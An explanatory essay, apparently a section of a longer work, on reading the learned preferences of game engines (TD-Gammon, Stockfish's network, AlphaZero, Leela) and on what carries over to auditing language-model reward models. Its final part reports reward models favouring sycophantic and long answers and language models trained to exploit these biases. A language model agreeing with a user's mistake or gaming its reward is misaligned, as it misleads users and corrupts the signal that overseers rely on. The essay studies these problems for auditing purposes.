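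TD-Gammon's moves show that it preferred splitting with a 2-1, since it split whenever it had the choice. This would be true even if splitting were a mistake. A program's own rollout can be used to estimate whether splitting wins more points, but the estimate is only as reliable as the program's play.

### Errors that cancel

TD-Gammon could make fine distinctions between moves even though its scores were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, because errors shared by all the candidate moves cancel out when the moves are compared. Tesauro thought the moves shared errors because the positions a player can reach on a given roll all come from the same position and look much alike.

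If the errors have a standard deviation σ, and the errors for two candidate positions have a correlation ρ, the error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 0.1 and no correlation, this is 0.14, which would obscure most of the differences that matter. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.995, which is plausible only for nearly identical positions.

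Tesauro could measure the errors exactly in a simpler task, in which both sides have all their men at home and only need to take them off. Each side has about 54,000 possible arrangements, few enough for a computer to work out the exact chances. Networks trained on this task chose moves well, even though they misjudged the probability of winning by about ten percentage points and good play often depended on differences of one point or less. With more training, their predictions kept improving, but their choice of moves usually peaked after tens of thousands of games and then got worse.

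The doubling cube offers no such protection. A player can offer to double the stakes, and an opponent who declines loses the current stake. If gammons and later doubles are left out, an opponent who accepts with a chance p of winning expects

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Declining loses 1 point, so the program should accept when p is above 25%. It compares one estimate with a fixed threshold, not with the estimate for a second position, so the error doesn't cancel. If the true chance is 23% and the network puts it at 28%, the program accepts and loses an extra 0.08 points on average. This is consistent with Robertie's assessment that TD-Gammon's play had few problems other than minor errors with the cube and in the endgame.

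TD-Gammon's scores are trustworthy for comparing alternative plays of the same roll, but a comparison between two unrelated positions can be wrong by more than a tenth of a point.

### Endgame technique and wasted moves

Kit Woolsey, another of the world's leading players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He thought its judgement in complex positions was "far better than mine", especially about when to take risks. It was less accurate in technical positions, when building up its home board with no enemy men in the way or bringing men home past an enemy point. People can often calculate the right play in such positions. Tesauro expected that searching one step deeper would remove many of these errors, which suggests that they came from imprecise scores rather than a settled preference for one kind of endgame.

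The raw-board network had been worse, finding the expert's move in only about 65% of a set of racing positions, in which the two sides can no longer hit or block each other. When Tesauro tested it against Gammontool, he let Gammontool's routine play the race for both sides.

He also trained separate networks, with only 52 inputs, on nothing but races. When they were far behind, with a small chance of winning the game and a small chance of losing a gammon, these networks wasted part of their movement on plays that looked like attempts to win. A person would make sure of saving the gammon.

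It would be easy to call this a taste for gambling, but a small error in one probability is enough to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe play never wins and loses a gammon 1% of the time, while a hopeful play wins 1% of the time and loses a gammon 5%:

| Play | Wins | Loses a gammon | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 1% | −1.01 |
| Hopeful, true chances | 1% | 5% | −1.03 |
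| Hopeful, as the network sees it | 3% | 5% | −0.99 |

Overestimating a 1% chance by two percentage points makes the hopeful play look better. Tesauro did not establish the cause, but he had warned that rare outcomes would be harder for networks to learn. The equity formula gives no bonus for risk, so a mistaken forecast is the more likely explanation.

### Simple rules first

TD-Gammon's preferences also changed in kind as it learned. In the first few thousand games, the networks learned elementary habits, such as hitting blots, avoiding blots of their own, making points and taking men off quickly. All of these fit a linear function of the inputs, which gives each feature a fixed value wherever it occurs. Tesauro found that this early function played better than a typical human beginner.

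TD-Gammon learned judgements that depend on context later, after tens of thousands of games. Early in a game the 7-point is valuable because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's men a safe place to land. Once the player's other men are home, the point is a liability because the two men on it still have to be brought in. A linear function has to give the 7-point the same value in both situations.

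The hidden units make the difference. If hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, uⱼᵢ its weight for input i, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the network's output, then a small change in input i changes the output in proportion to

Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) uⱼᵢ

Each hⱼ depends on the whole board, so the value of the 7-point does too, and it can change sign. At the linear stage, someone could have read a meaningful weight for the 7-point from the network, but later its value can be determined only when the rest of the position is given.

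### How much came from the game itself

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, asked whether TD-Gammon's success owed much to temporal difference learning. They used almost the same inputs as TD-Gammon, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, but replaced the learning method with about the simplest one available. They started with every weight at zero, then added random noise to the current champion and played the altered copy against it.

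At first a winning challenger replaced the champion, and progress soon stalled because lucky challengers displaced better champions. Pollack and Blair then had the two networks play games in pairs, swapping sides with the same dice. When a challenger won enough games, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a fairly good program that Tesauro had trained on human choices. Their best networks reached about 45%, which they judged similar to Tesauro's networks of 1992. These networks, too, were weak in the endgame.

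They gave most of the credit to backgammon itself and to self-play, which supplies an opponent of the right strength. While the two sides can still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stays between 15% and 85%, so nearly every move has consequences to learn from. The dice also keep self-play from repeating the same few games, a problem that held back KnightCap in chess. In another test, networks that trained against a fixed opponent learned less than one that trained against itself.

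The learning method still mattered. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule for making the challenges harder, only one network was competitive. When they made the schedule depend on how often challengers won, all ten were competitive. They did not claim that hill-climbing was as good as temporal difference learning in general. With the help of hand-made inputs and search, TD-Gammon's later versions were far stronger than anything they evolved. Tesauro disagreed with some of their conclusions in a commentary in the same issue of the journal.

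Pollack and Blair compared results rather than opening moves, so their experiment explains a level of skill better than it explains preferences. They also counted every win as one point in training, with nothing extra for gammons. By Keith's figures, a perfect player who valued all wins equally would slot with 4-1, whereas TD-Gammon split.

Tesauro's 1992 comparison is more informative about style, because it changed what the networks learned from and kept the game and the inputs the same. The self-taught networks tended to run and to get into tactical fights over blots. The networks that copied an expert tended to play slower positions built on blocking, as that expert did. The best self-taught network won 55% of 10,000 games against an expert-trained one. Tesauro described the styles from observation and gave no counts, but the rules of backgammon can't explain a difference this broad,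 because they were the same for both.

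## Neural evaluations and the use of hand-written terms to examine them

Gerald Tesauro could explain two of the 40 hidden units in his 1992 backgammon network by looking at their weights. Chess networks are much larger, and researchers rarely try to read them that way. They usually compare a network's scores and internal activity with quantities that people already understand. The hand-written evaluation functions that the networks replaced are a convenient source of such quantities.

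### What Giraffe learned from its own games

With Giraffe, Matthew Lai wanted a network to learn the whole evaluation by itself, but he still had to choose its inputs. If each input recorded whether a certain piece stood on a certain square, moving a bishop one square along its diagonal would change the inputs as much as moving it across the board, although the short move usually matters less. Lai therefore gave the network each piece's coordinates, so that similar positions would have similar inputs. To compare formats, he trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of 5 million positions.

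Lai's final 363 inputs also include the least valuable attacker and defender of each square, and how far each queen, rook and bishop can move in each direction. Adding the same mobility information for kings, knights and pawns did not help. Lai took this to mean that the network could learn by itself how those pieces move.

He first trained the network to count material, which took a few seconds, and then switched to TDLeaf(λ). Before each adjustment to the network, the program played against itself for 12 moves from each of 256 positions. Training took about 72 hours on a 20-core machine.

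Lai measured progress with the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that he kept out of training. It covers 15 themes, such as control of open files and the relative value of bishops and knights, with 100 positions each. The best move in a position earns 10 points and some alternatives earn fewer, for a maximum of 15,000. Giraffe scored about 6,000 when it could only count material and about 9,500 after training.

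The improvement is good evidence that Giraffe learned to judge more than material. Lai also argued that it had probably learned patterns "that have not yet been studied by humans", since it had found its features through self-play. The test can't support this, because people had already named all 15 themes, and a network that had learned only those could have scored just as well. Lai did not identify an unstudied pattern in the network or its games, whereas experts studying TD-Gammon had particular moves to examine, such as splitting with a 4-1.

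### Stockfish gives up its named terms

Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") on 6 August 2020 and first released it in version 12. Yu Nasu had designed this type of network for shogi. Its inputs describe which pieces stand where, and a move changes only a few of them. The engine can therefore update most of the first layer's results instead of recalculating them, much as older engines updated their piece-square totals. The remaining layers are small.

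By version 14.1, the later layers came in eight copies with different weights, and the engine chose one by the number of pieces on the board. With n pieces, it used copy (n − 1)/4, rounded down, so it used copy 7 for the starting position and copy 0 for a position with four pieces. These copies serve roughly the same purpose as the old middlegame and endgame weights, but with fixed borders between them. Because Hans Berliner had trouble with borders in BKG, researchers could check whether the score jumps when a capture makes the engine switch copies.

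The training target also differs from those used for Texel's weights and Stockfish's old ones. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so it learned to predict what a search would find. Shannon's formula left forks to the search, but a network trained on search results can account for a fork in its score without searching.

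According to Stockfish's release note, version 12 typically wins at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it loses. Doggers reports the gain in the title of *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation in the program for another three years, without developing it further, because they thought it might lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. This "did not materialize", according to Next Chess Move's copy of the change that removed the evaluation.

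Stockfish 16.1, released on 24 February 2024, was the first version without the classical evaluation, as Stockfish's notes say. Soszynski, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, dates the removal to 11 July, after version 16 had come out on 30 June 2023, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A Lichess forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, instead dates the removal to August 2023 and says the old evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network.

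Stockfish no longer has separate scores for mobility or king safety without its old hand-written evaluation. Removing a piece from the board, as Tang and colleagues did with Stockfish 17, still gives an estimate of a knight's value in one position, but it does not show how much of that value comes from mobility and how much from threatening the enemy king. To study such factors, researchers have used the hand-written terms in older versions of Stockfish.

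### Looking for Stockfish's terms inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero. Its network has a value output, which predicts the result of the game, and a policy output, which gives each move a probability. Twenty layers (strictly, blocks of layers) precede these outputs, and each produces 16,384 numbers called activations.

The researchers defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They used the terms of Stockfish 8, from 2016, as concepts and wrote 116 more, such as whether the position contains a fork or a pin. They then took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated each concept's value and recorded AlphaZero's activations.

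For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. If z stands for the activations in a position and c for the true value of the concept, the probe's prediction is

ĉ = w · z + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute mobility itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then be weak evidence about AlphaZero.

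They scored the probes on 30,000 new positions with r², which compares a probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of guessing the average)

If a term typically varies by 100 centipawns around its average and the probe is typically wrong by 50, then r² is 1 − 50²/100², or 0.75.

A high r² means little without a baseline, because every concept in the study, such as mobility, can be calculated from the board. The network can only put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If a probe does better on layer 10 than on the input, the layers in between have done part of the calculation. As a second control, they assigned each position a random number and trained probes to predict it, to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary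 values.

Stockfish 8's total score was surprisingly easy to predict from the network's activations, with r² exceeding 0.75 by layer 10 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Many concepts started to become predictable at around 32,000 steps. Accuracy in predicting checkmate threats rose all the way through the network, so its activations reflect some of the opponent's possible replies before any search.

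Other concepts never became predictable, especially ones about pawns. AlphaZero may still take pawn structure into account. There are more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations, and the penalty on the weights discourages the probe from using many activations.

McGrath and colleagues also found a pattern in the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because its quiescence search will find it. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to account for captures. The disagreement therefore comes from how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search, and a reader could easily mistake it for a difference in chess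 judgement.

### Fitting AlphaZero's value to a few terms

A successful probe still leaves open whether the concept affects AlphaZero's scores. McGrath and colleagues therefore turned the problem around and predicted the value output v from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as v. The researchers used six of Stockfish's terms and divided each by its standard deviation so that the weights would be comparable. They repeated the fit at different points in training.

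Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, separately compared games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. He saw a random sample of 100 games from each pairing and wrote down his impressions before seeing the other results.

| Training steps | What the regression found | What Kramnik saw in the games |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to predict the value | A crude grasp of material, with bad exchanges |
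| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to matter | A solid grasp of material, but misjudged attacks |
| 64,000 | These terms remain important | Better judgement of king safety and long-term sacrifices |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the traditional ones | Much better judgement of which attacks will succeed |

Few studies of game engines compare weights with play this directly. Here the two largely agree, with material coming first in both and king safety following. However, the agreement concerns the order in which AlphaZero learned, which most players would have guessed. It is weaker evidence that the final weights describe the finished program's style.

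AlphaZero's opening moves give a reason for caution. The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings in chess, and Black's two main replies are 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. These are the probabilities that the finished networks gave to each reply before any search:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 |
|---|---|---|
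| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

Two runs developed a strong preference for one reply and two for the other, although chess theory rates the replies about equal. Self-play may have turned a small early lead for one reply into a strong preference, since a network learns from games its earlier versions played. Yet when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second training run, the concepts developed in nearly the same way. Networks can apparently represent king safety and mobility in similar ways and still choose differently within the first three moves.

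### Stockfish's network against Stockfish's old terms

For a few years Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network, so researchers could compare them directly. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) scored 100,000 positions with both evaluations in Stockfish 14.1, then tried to predict the network's score from the hand-written terms.

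They measured each term's contribution with Shapley values, which divide r² among the terms. The method adds the terms to the regression one at a time, in many different orders, and averages the rise in r² from each. Suppose a term for castling and a term for pawn shelter each explain 30% of the variation alone and 32% together. The first one added gets 30 points and the second gets 2, so each averages 16. Shapley values treat overlapping terms more fairly than a single weight does, but they don't show which of them the network relies on.

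| Term | Contribution to the network's score | Contribution to the hand-written score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (reduces the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (combinations such as two bishops) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

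When five small terms for individual piece types are included, the right-hand column adds up to 1, as it should, because the hand-written score is the sum of its terms. The left-hand column adds up to 0.75. Shapley values for r² should add up to the share of variation explained, so this total implies that the hand-written terms explain 75% of the variation in the network's scores, but Pálsson and Björnsson write that they explain less than 50%. If both figures come from the same regression, one of them is wrong. With either figure, the hand-written terms leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

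King safety shows the largest relative drop, with less than a quarter of the contribution it makes to the hand-written score. This small contribution belongs to Stockfish's old formula for king safety, and the network seems to have learned a better one. Pálsson and Björnsson checked positions in which the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides and concluded that the network does not neglect king safety. The hand-written evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation reflected more realistically whether the attack would succeed.

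Threats are a similar case. The old term contributes almost nothing, yet in those positions the network was better than the old version of Stockfish at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. It recognised them without looking ahead, while the old version needed a search. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath and colleagues attributed AlphaZero's similar ability to its learning to choose moves as well as score positions. Stockfish's network only learns to score positions, so the ability doesn't depend on learning to choose moves. In Stockfish, it probably comes from training the network on the results of a search.

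They also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. All the concepts were easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. Accuracy rose more than fourfold for "winnable" but hardly changed for "space". This fits the table, where "winnable" is the second most important term and "space" is one of the least important. The match between probe accuracy and importance is less reliable than these two examples suggest.

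### Information that a network holds but may not need

A probe can detect information about a concept in a network's activations, but the network may not use that information. Some of it may just be left over from the input. The probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, since the substitute will usually accompany the concept there too.

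It is difficult to change one concept in a chess position without changing another, which makes it hard to test whether that concept alone affects the score. Suppose White can capture Black's queen, which is pinned to the king. Moving the queen to safety would remove the threat to it but also put Black in check. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but this may create a pattern that no real position produces, and the later layers may respond to it in meaningless ways.

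Pálsson and Björnsson used a more direct test in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They trained Stockfish's network several times from scratch, each time leaving out every position that contained a certain concept. To exclude the bishop pair, for example, they left out positions in which only one side had two bishops. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

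| Positions left out of training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers included the last concept as a control and expected it to be useless, and leaving it out may not have reduced playing strength at all. Probes predicted the two-bishop and two-knight concepts almost equally well, but leaving out the two-bishop concept reduced strength twice as much as leaving out the two-knight concept. Someone who had only the probe results would have rated the two as equally important.

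Over all six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo lost was between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the type of probe. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so this one could be due to chance. Elo lost correlated more strongly, at between 0.83 and 0.92, with how far a probe's accuracy fell when the network had never seen the concept in training, though six concepts are still very few. Measuring that fall also requires retraining the network, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but often isn't for larger ones.

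The restricted networks also scored pieces differently. The one trained without a queen advantage valued the queen at about half a pawn less than the normal network did. The one trained without a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, while the one trained without a knight-pair advantage overvalued the second knight. The researchers knew the cause of each change because they had introduced it themselves, whereas nobody knew what had caused Texel's odd weights.

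A probe can also miss information that a network has stored. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction showed this. The network must have stored the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't detect. A probe that was itself a small neural network measured more accurately what the 32 numbers contained.

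Several studies have found that probes for some concepts work better in a network's early layers than in its later ones. In AlphaZero, this was true of probes for threats and piece differences, which did much worse in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another chess network and a drift towards "alien representations" in the deeper ones. The paper tried several kinds of probe, which strengthens the finding. But lower accuracy can mean that the network has dropped a concept, combined it with others or stored it in a more complicated form, and only the first would make its reasoning alien.

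The same paper tested the network on Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Probe accuracy fell significantly, so part of what looked like a general concept may have been familiarity with positions that arise from normal openings.

Behavioural tests offer another check. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They probed the network for concepts and tested whether the program's moves used them. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary, the search discovered concepts during self-play before the network learned to represent them. A probe of the network at that stage would have missed something the whole program could already do.

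All these methods start from a written list of concepts. If a network relies on a pattern nobody has named, no probe will test for it, and it may show up only as variation that the known terms can't explain. The unexplained quarter or more of the variation in Stockfish's scores may include such patterns, but it also includes better versions of old ideas, such as king safety. McGrath and colleagues tried to get around this by breaking AlphaZero's activations into recurring components without using a list, though they call the results preliminary. Later researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, so at least some patterns of the kind Lai suspected exist.

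### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learns the way AlphaZero does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a 15-layer Leela network and used Stockfish's old hand-written terms to describe its choice of moves.

They first worked out which move each layer would choose by switching off what all the later layers add and passing the result straight to the policy output. The moves got better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the policy's rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the last.

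The improvement wasn't steady for individual positions. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half end in checkmate.

The middle layers may have found the right move by luck. Earlier research had found that this network looks ahead, meaning that its activations contain information about later moves and the network uses that information. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the player's next move after the winning one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved.

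They also interfered with the calculation, which a probe can't do, by setting to zero a single number that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In one puzzle, this lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In about 62% of the forgotten puzzles, removing this one number had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 numbers in the same part of the network. The network was evidently using its look-ahead in many of these puzzles, even though it chose a different move.

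To find out what the last layers preferred instead, the researchers measured how much each layer's choice of moves would change one of Stockfish 8's terms:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(now)]

π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose there are two moves, a quiet one that improves the player's own king safety by 20 centipawns and a sacrifice that worsens it by 30. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or +5. A layer that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of +15.

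Unlike a probe, this measures a tendency in play. Stockfish's king-safety formula is used only to describe the moves, so the result doesn't depend on whether the network contains anything like it. Early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king, while the last layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this shift caused the mistakes. They altered the activations at the second-to-last layer so that the network would put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network's solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously got wrong and failed 129 it had got right. It also solved 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect.

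This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. It is less clear that the change only uncovered solutions the network had already found, because it also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so almost any change that makes play more aggressive will help solve them, but the same change might lose ordinary games. The last layer raised the policy's rating by about 600 points, so it does far more good than harm overall.

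The training target doesn't explain the mistakes either. Leela's policy learns to copy the moves that a search picks. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its effort went to the winning move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. More likely, it learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it fails. Texel's penalty for a queen on b7 may be a simple version of the same problem.

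The value output of Leela's network also conflicted with its policy output in 97% of these puzzles, scoring the position after the winning move above the position after the move that the policy chose. The full engine uses the policy to guide its search and the value output to score the positions it reaches. With enough search it finds the winning moves again, but it needs more than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

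## What carries over to auditing reward models and value functions

Leela scores positions and chooses moves with two outputs of one network, whereas developers of language models usually use separate networks for these tasks. A reward model scores answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. An auditor can examine either network to find out what the system has learned to favour, and will face many of the problems that engine programmers had with their weights.

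### How a reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another AI model, which answer is better. The network learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

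If the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose the first 82% of the time. The error for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. Here the error is 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second. Training lowers the average error over all pairs.

This is the same curve as in Texel tuning and the Elo formula, on a different scale. A lead of one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Texel's labels also fix the zero point, because a score of zero has to predict an even result. Comparisons between answers leave the zero point arbitrary, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any predictions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models on the same prompt and the same set of possible replies.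 The average score was −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another, but this difference doesn't show which model scores more strictly.

A reward model serves a different purpose from a value function. In chess, the rules supply the reward and the evaluation function estimates the value, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) estimates value separately for human play and best play, because the same position can be worth more to a stronger player.

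For a language model, the reward model takes the place of the game's rules and scores the finished answer. A value function estimates that reward from a partial answer. Texel's tuner fits an evaluation function to labels much as developers fit a reward model. However, if a chess program overrates a position, the end of the game can correct the error, while training provides no later result to correct a reward model that overrates an answer.

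The trained language model is different again, because it also keeps some of its earlier habits. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. With β = 1, suppose a model at first gives answer A nine times out of ten, and the reward model scores answer B higher:

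| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% |
| After training, if B scores 1 higher | 77% | 23% |
| After training, if B scores 3 higher | 31% | 69% |

Someone who knew only that B scored 1 higher would guess wrong about which answer the trained model usually gives.

The largest difference from games is in the labels. A game's result can be a poor guide to the value of a single position, but nobody disputes who won. A preference label is a person's judgement, and many people can make the same mistake. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, collecting more labels reinforces that error in the reward model.

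The economics survey compares chess evaluation with value functions but doesn't discuss audits. The researchers who audited language models didn't set out to test lessons from game engines either, so the parallels that follow are inferences.

### Length, agreement and other proxies

Texel's penalty for a queen on b7 was probably a proxy for a poisoned pawn. Reward models also rely on proxies, and length is the best known of several that researchers have measured. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not the answers are helpful.

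Some of the correlation between length and score is justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise levels off beyond about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer who removed the whole correlation would also remove the credit for useful detail. Engine programmers had the same problem with mobile bishops, because part of the bonus for having both bishops was justified and part belonged to another term.

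Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is easier to call a mistake, at least when the user is wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. The researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user had suggested nothing, so any change after a wrong suggestion must come from the suggestion. All five models showed statistically significant sycophancy, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

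*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's misconception. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. For each prompt containing a misconception, the experiment generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then compared their average scores. Agreement scored higher on average for a significant share of the prompts, and the share was similar across several kinds of reward model. Training a language model on those scores rewards it for repeating the user's mistake.

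The lesson that a learned score absorbs whatever accompanies success holds up well, and so does the lesson about overlapping terms. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which answers exploiting length bias and answers exploiting sycophancy produced nearly the same internal activity in a reward model. A detector trained to catch one kind of answer also caught the other, and a language model trained to exploit one bias became worse on both. Penalising only length may therefore shift the pressure to another bias, much as the pawn's value moved into other terms when Desperado tuned a full evaluation.

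The remedy from chess carries over less well. Österlund could propose a separate rule for poisoned pawns because they are easy to define. *One Bias After Another* classes sycophancy among the biases that resist simple linear corrections, because the direction inside the network that represents agreement with the user largely coincides with the direction that represents the reward. Removing the agreement direction would therefore damage the reward as well.

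### Reward models with named terms

Some researchers have gone back to something like a hand-written evaluation function. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started from a document describing how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They had a Claude model turn it into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or helping with harmful acts. A language model scores each answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

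To keep the weights readable, they made harsh feedback and soft feedback separate items, so a higher score always means more of one thing. They also fitted weights for only 89 items, mostly those that varied enough in the experiments, because the data held little information about the rest. Texel's tuner had no such filter and gave a white king on b8 a bonus of two pawns.

The researchers had a language model rank candidate answers according to the constitution, then used regression to find the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this with three models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The weight for sycophancy was positive with Gemma's rankings, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero with Qwen's rankings and negative with GPT-OSS's.

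This is the closest parallel to Texel's odd weights, and the same explanations are possible. Gemma may really have ranked flattering answers higher, as earlier studies of preference labels suggest, or flattering answers may have shared some other quality that no item covered. The fitted weight can't show which is right, and neither can the three signs, because each model supplied its own rankings.

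Gaebler and colleagues tested what the weight does. For each prompt, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward and trained the language model on it. They then asked the model to rate the same poem or mathematical solution twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A larger penalty for sycophancy made the two ratings differ less. This also held for written arguments, which they had kept out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the scoring is imprecise, so a flattering answer can get a low sycophancy score and be picked.

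They also fitted a version that kept desirable items from getting negative weights and undesirable ones from getting positive weights, and its results were similar. Samuel likewise fixed the sign of one term, the piece difference. This is a sensible precaution, but once the developer imposes a weight's sign, that sign is no longer evidence about the labels.

Raising the weight for fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful, but it also made them more willing to help with harmful requests and made some models' political answers more liberal. Changing the weights for liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean but left harmfulness almost unchanged.

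A missing term can even be useful. The researchers added gender bias to the labels for a job-recommendation task by switching some choices towards the stereotype. Ordinary neural reward models passed the bias on to the language models they trained. The reward model built from named items passed on little of it, because its discrimination item records only whether people were treated differently, and no item records which group gained. In chess, a missing term mostly caused trouble because other weights absorbed its effect. That could happen here too if another item correlated with stereotyped recommendations.

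Overall, this is good evidence that named weights let a developer find and correct a mistake, but weaker evidence about ordinary reward models. On prompts about helpfulness and harm, the versions fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another, but agreement was lower on the other tasks. The terms are also less objective than in chess, because a sycophancy score depends on the model that assigns it, whereas two programmers will count the same number of doubled pawns. In these experiments the same model scored the items and ranked the answers, so it could make the same error in both.

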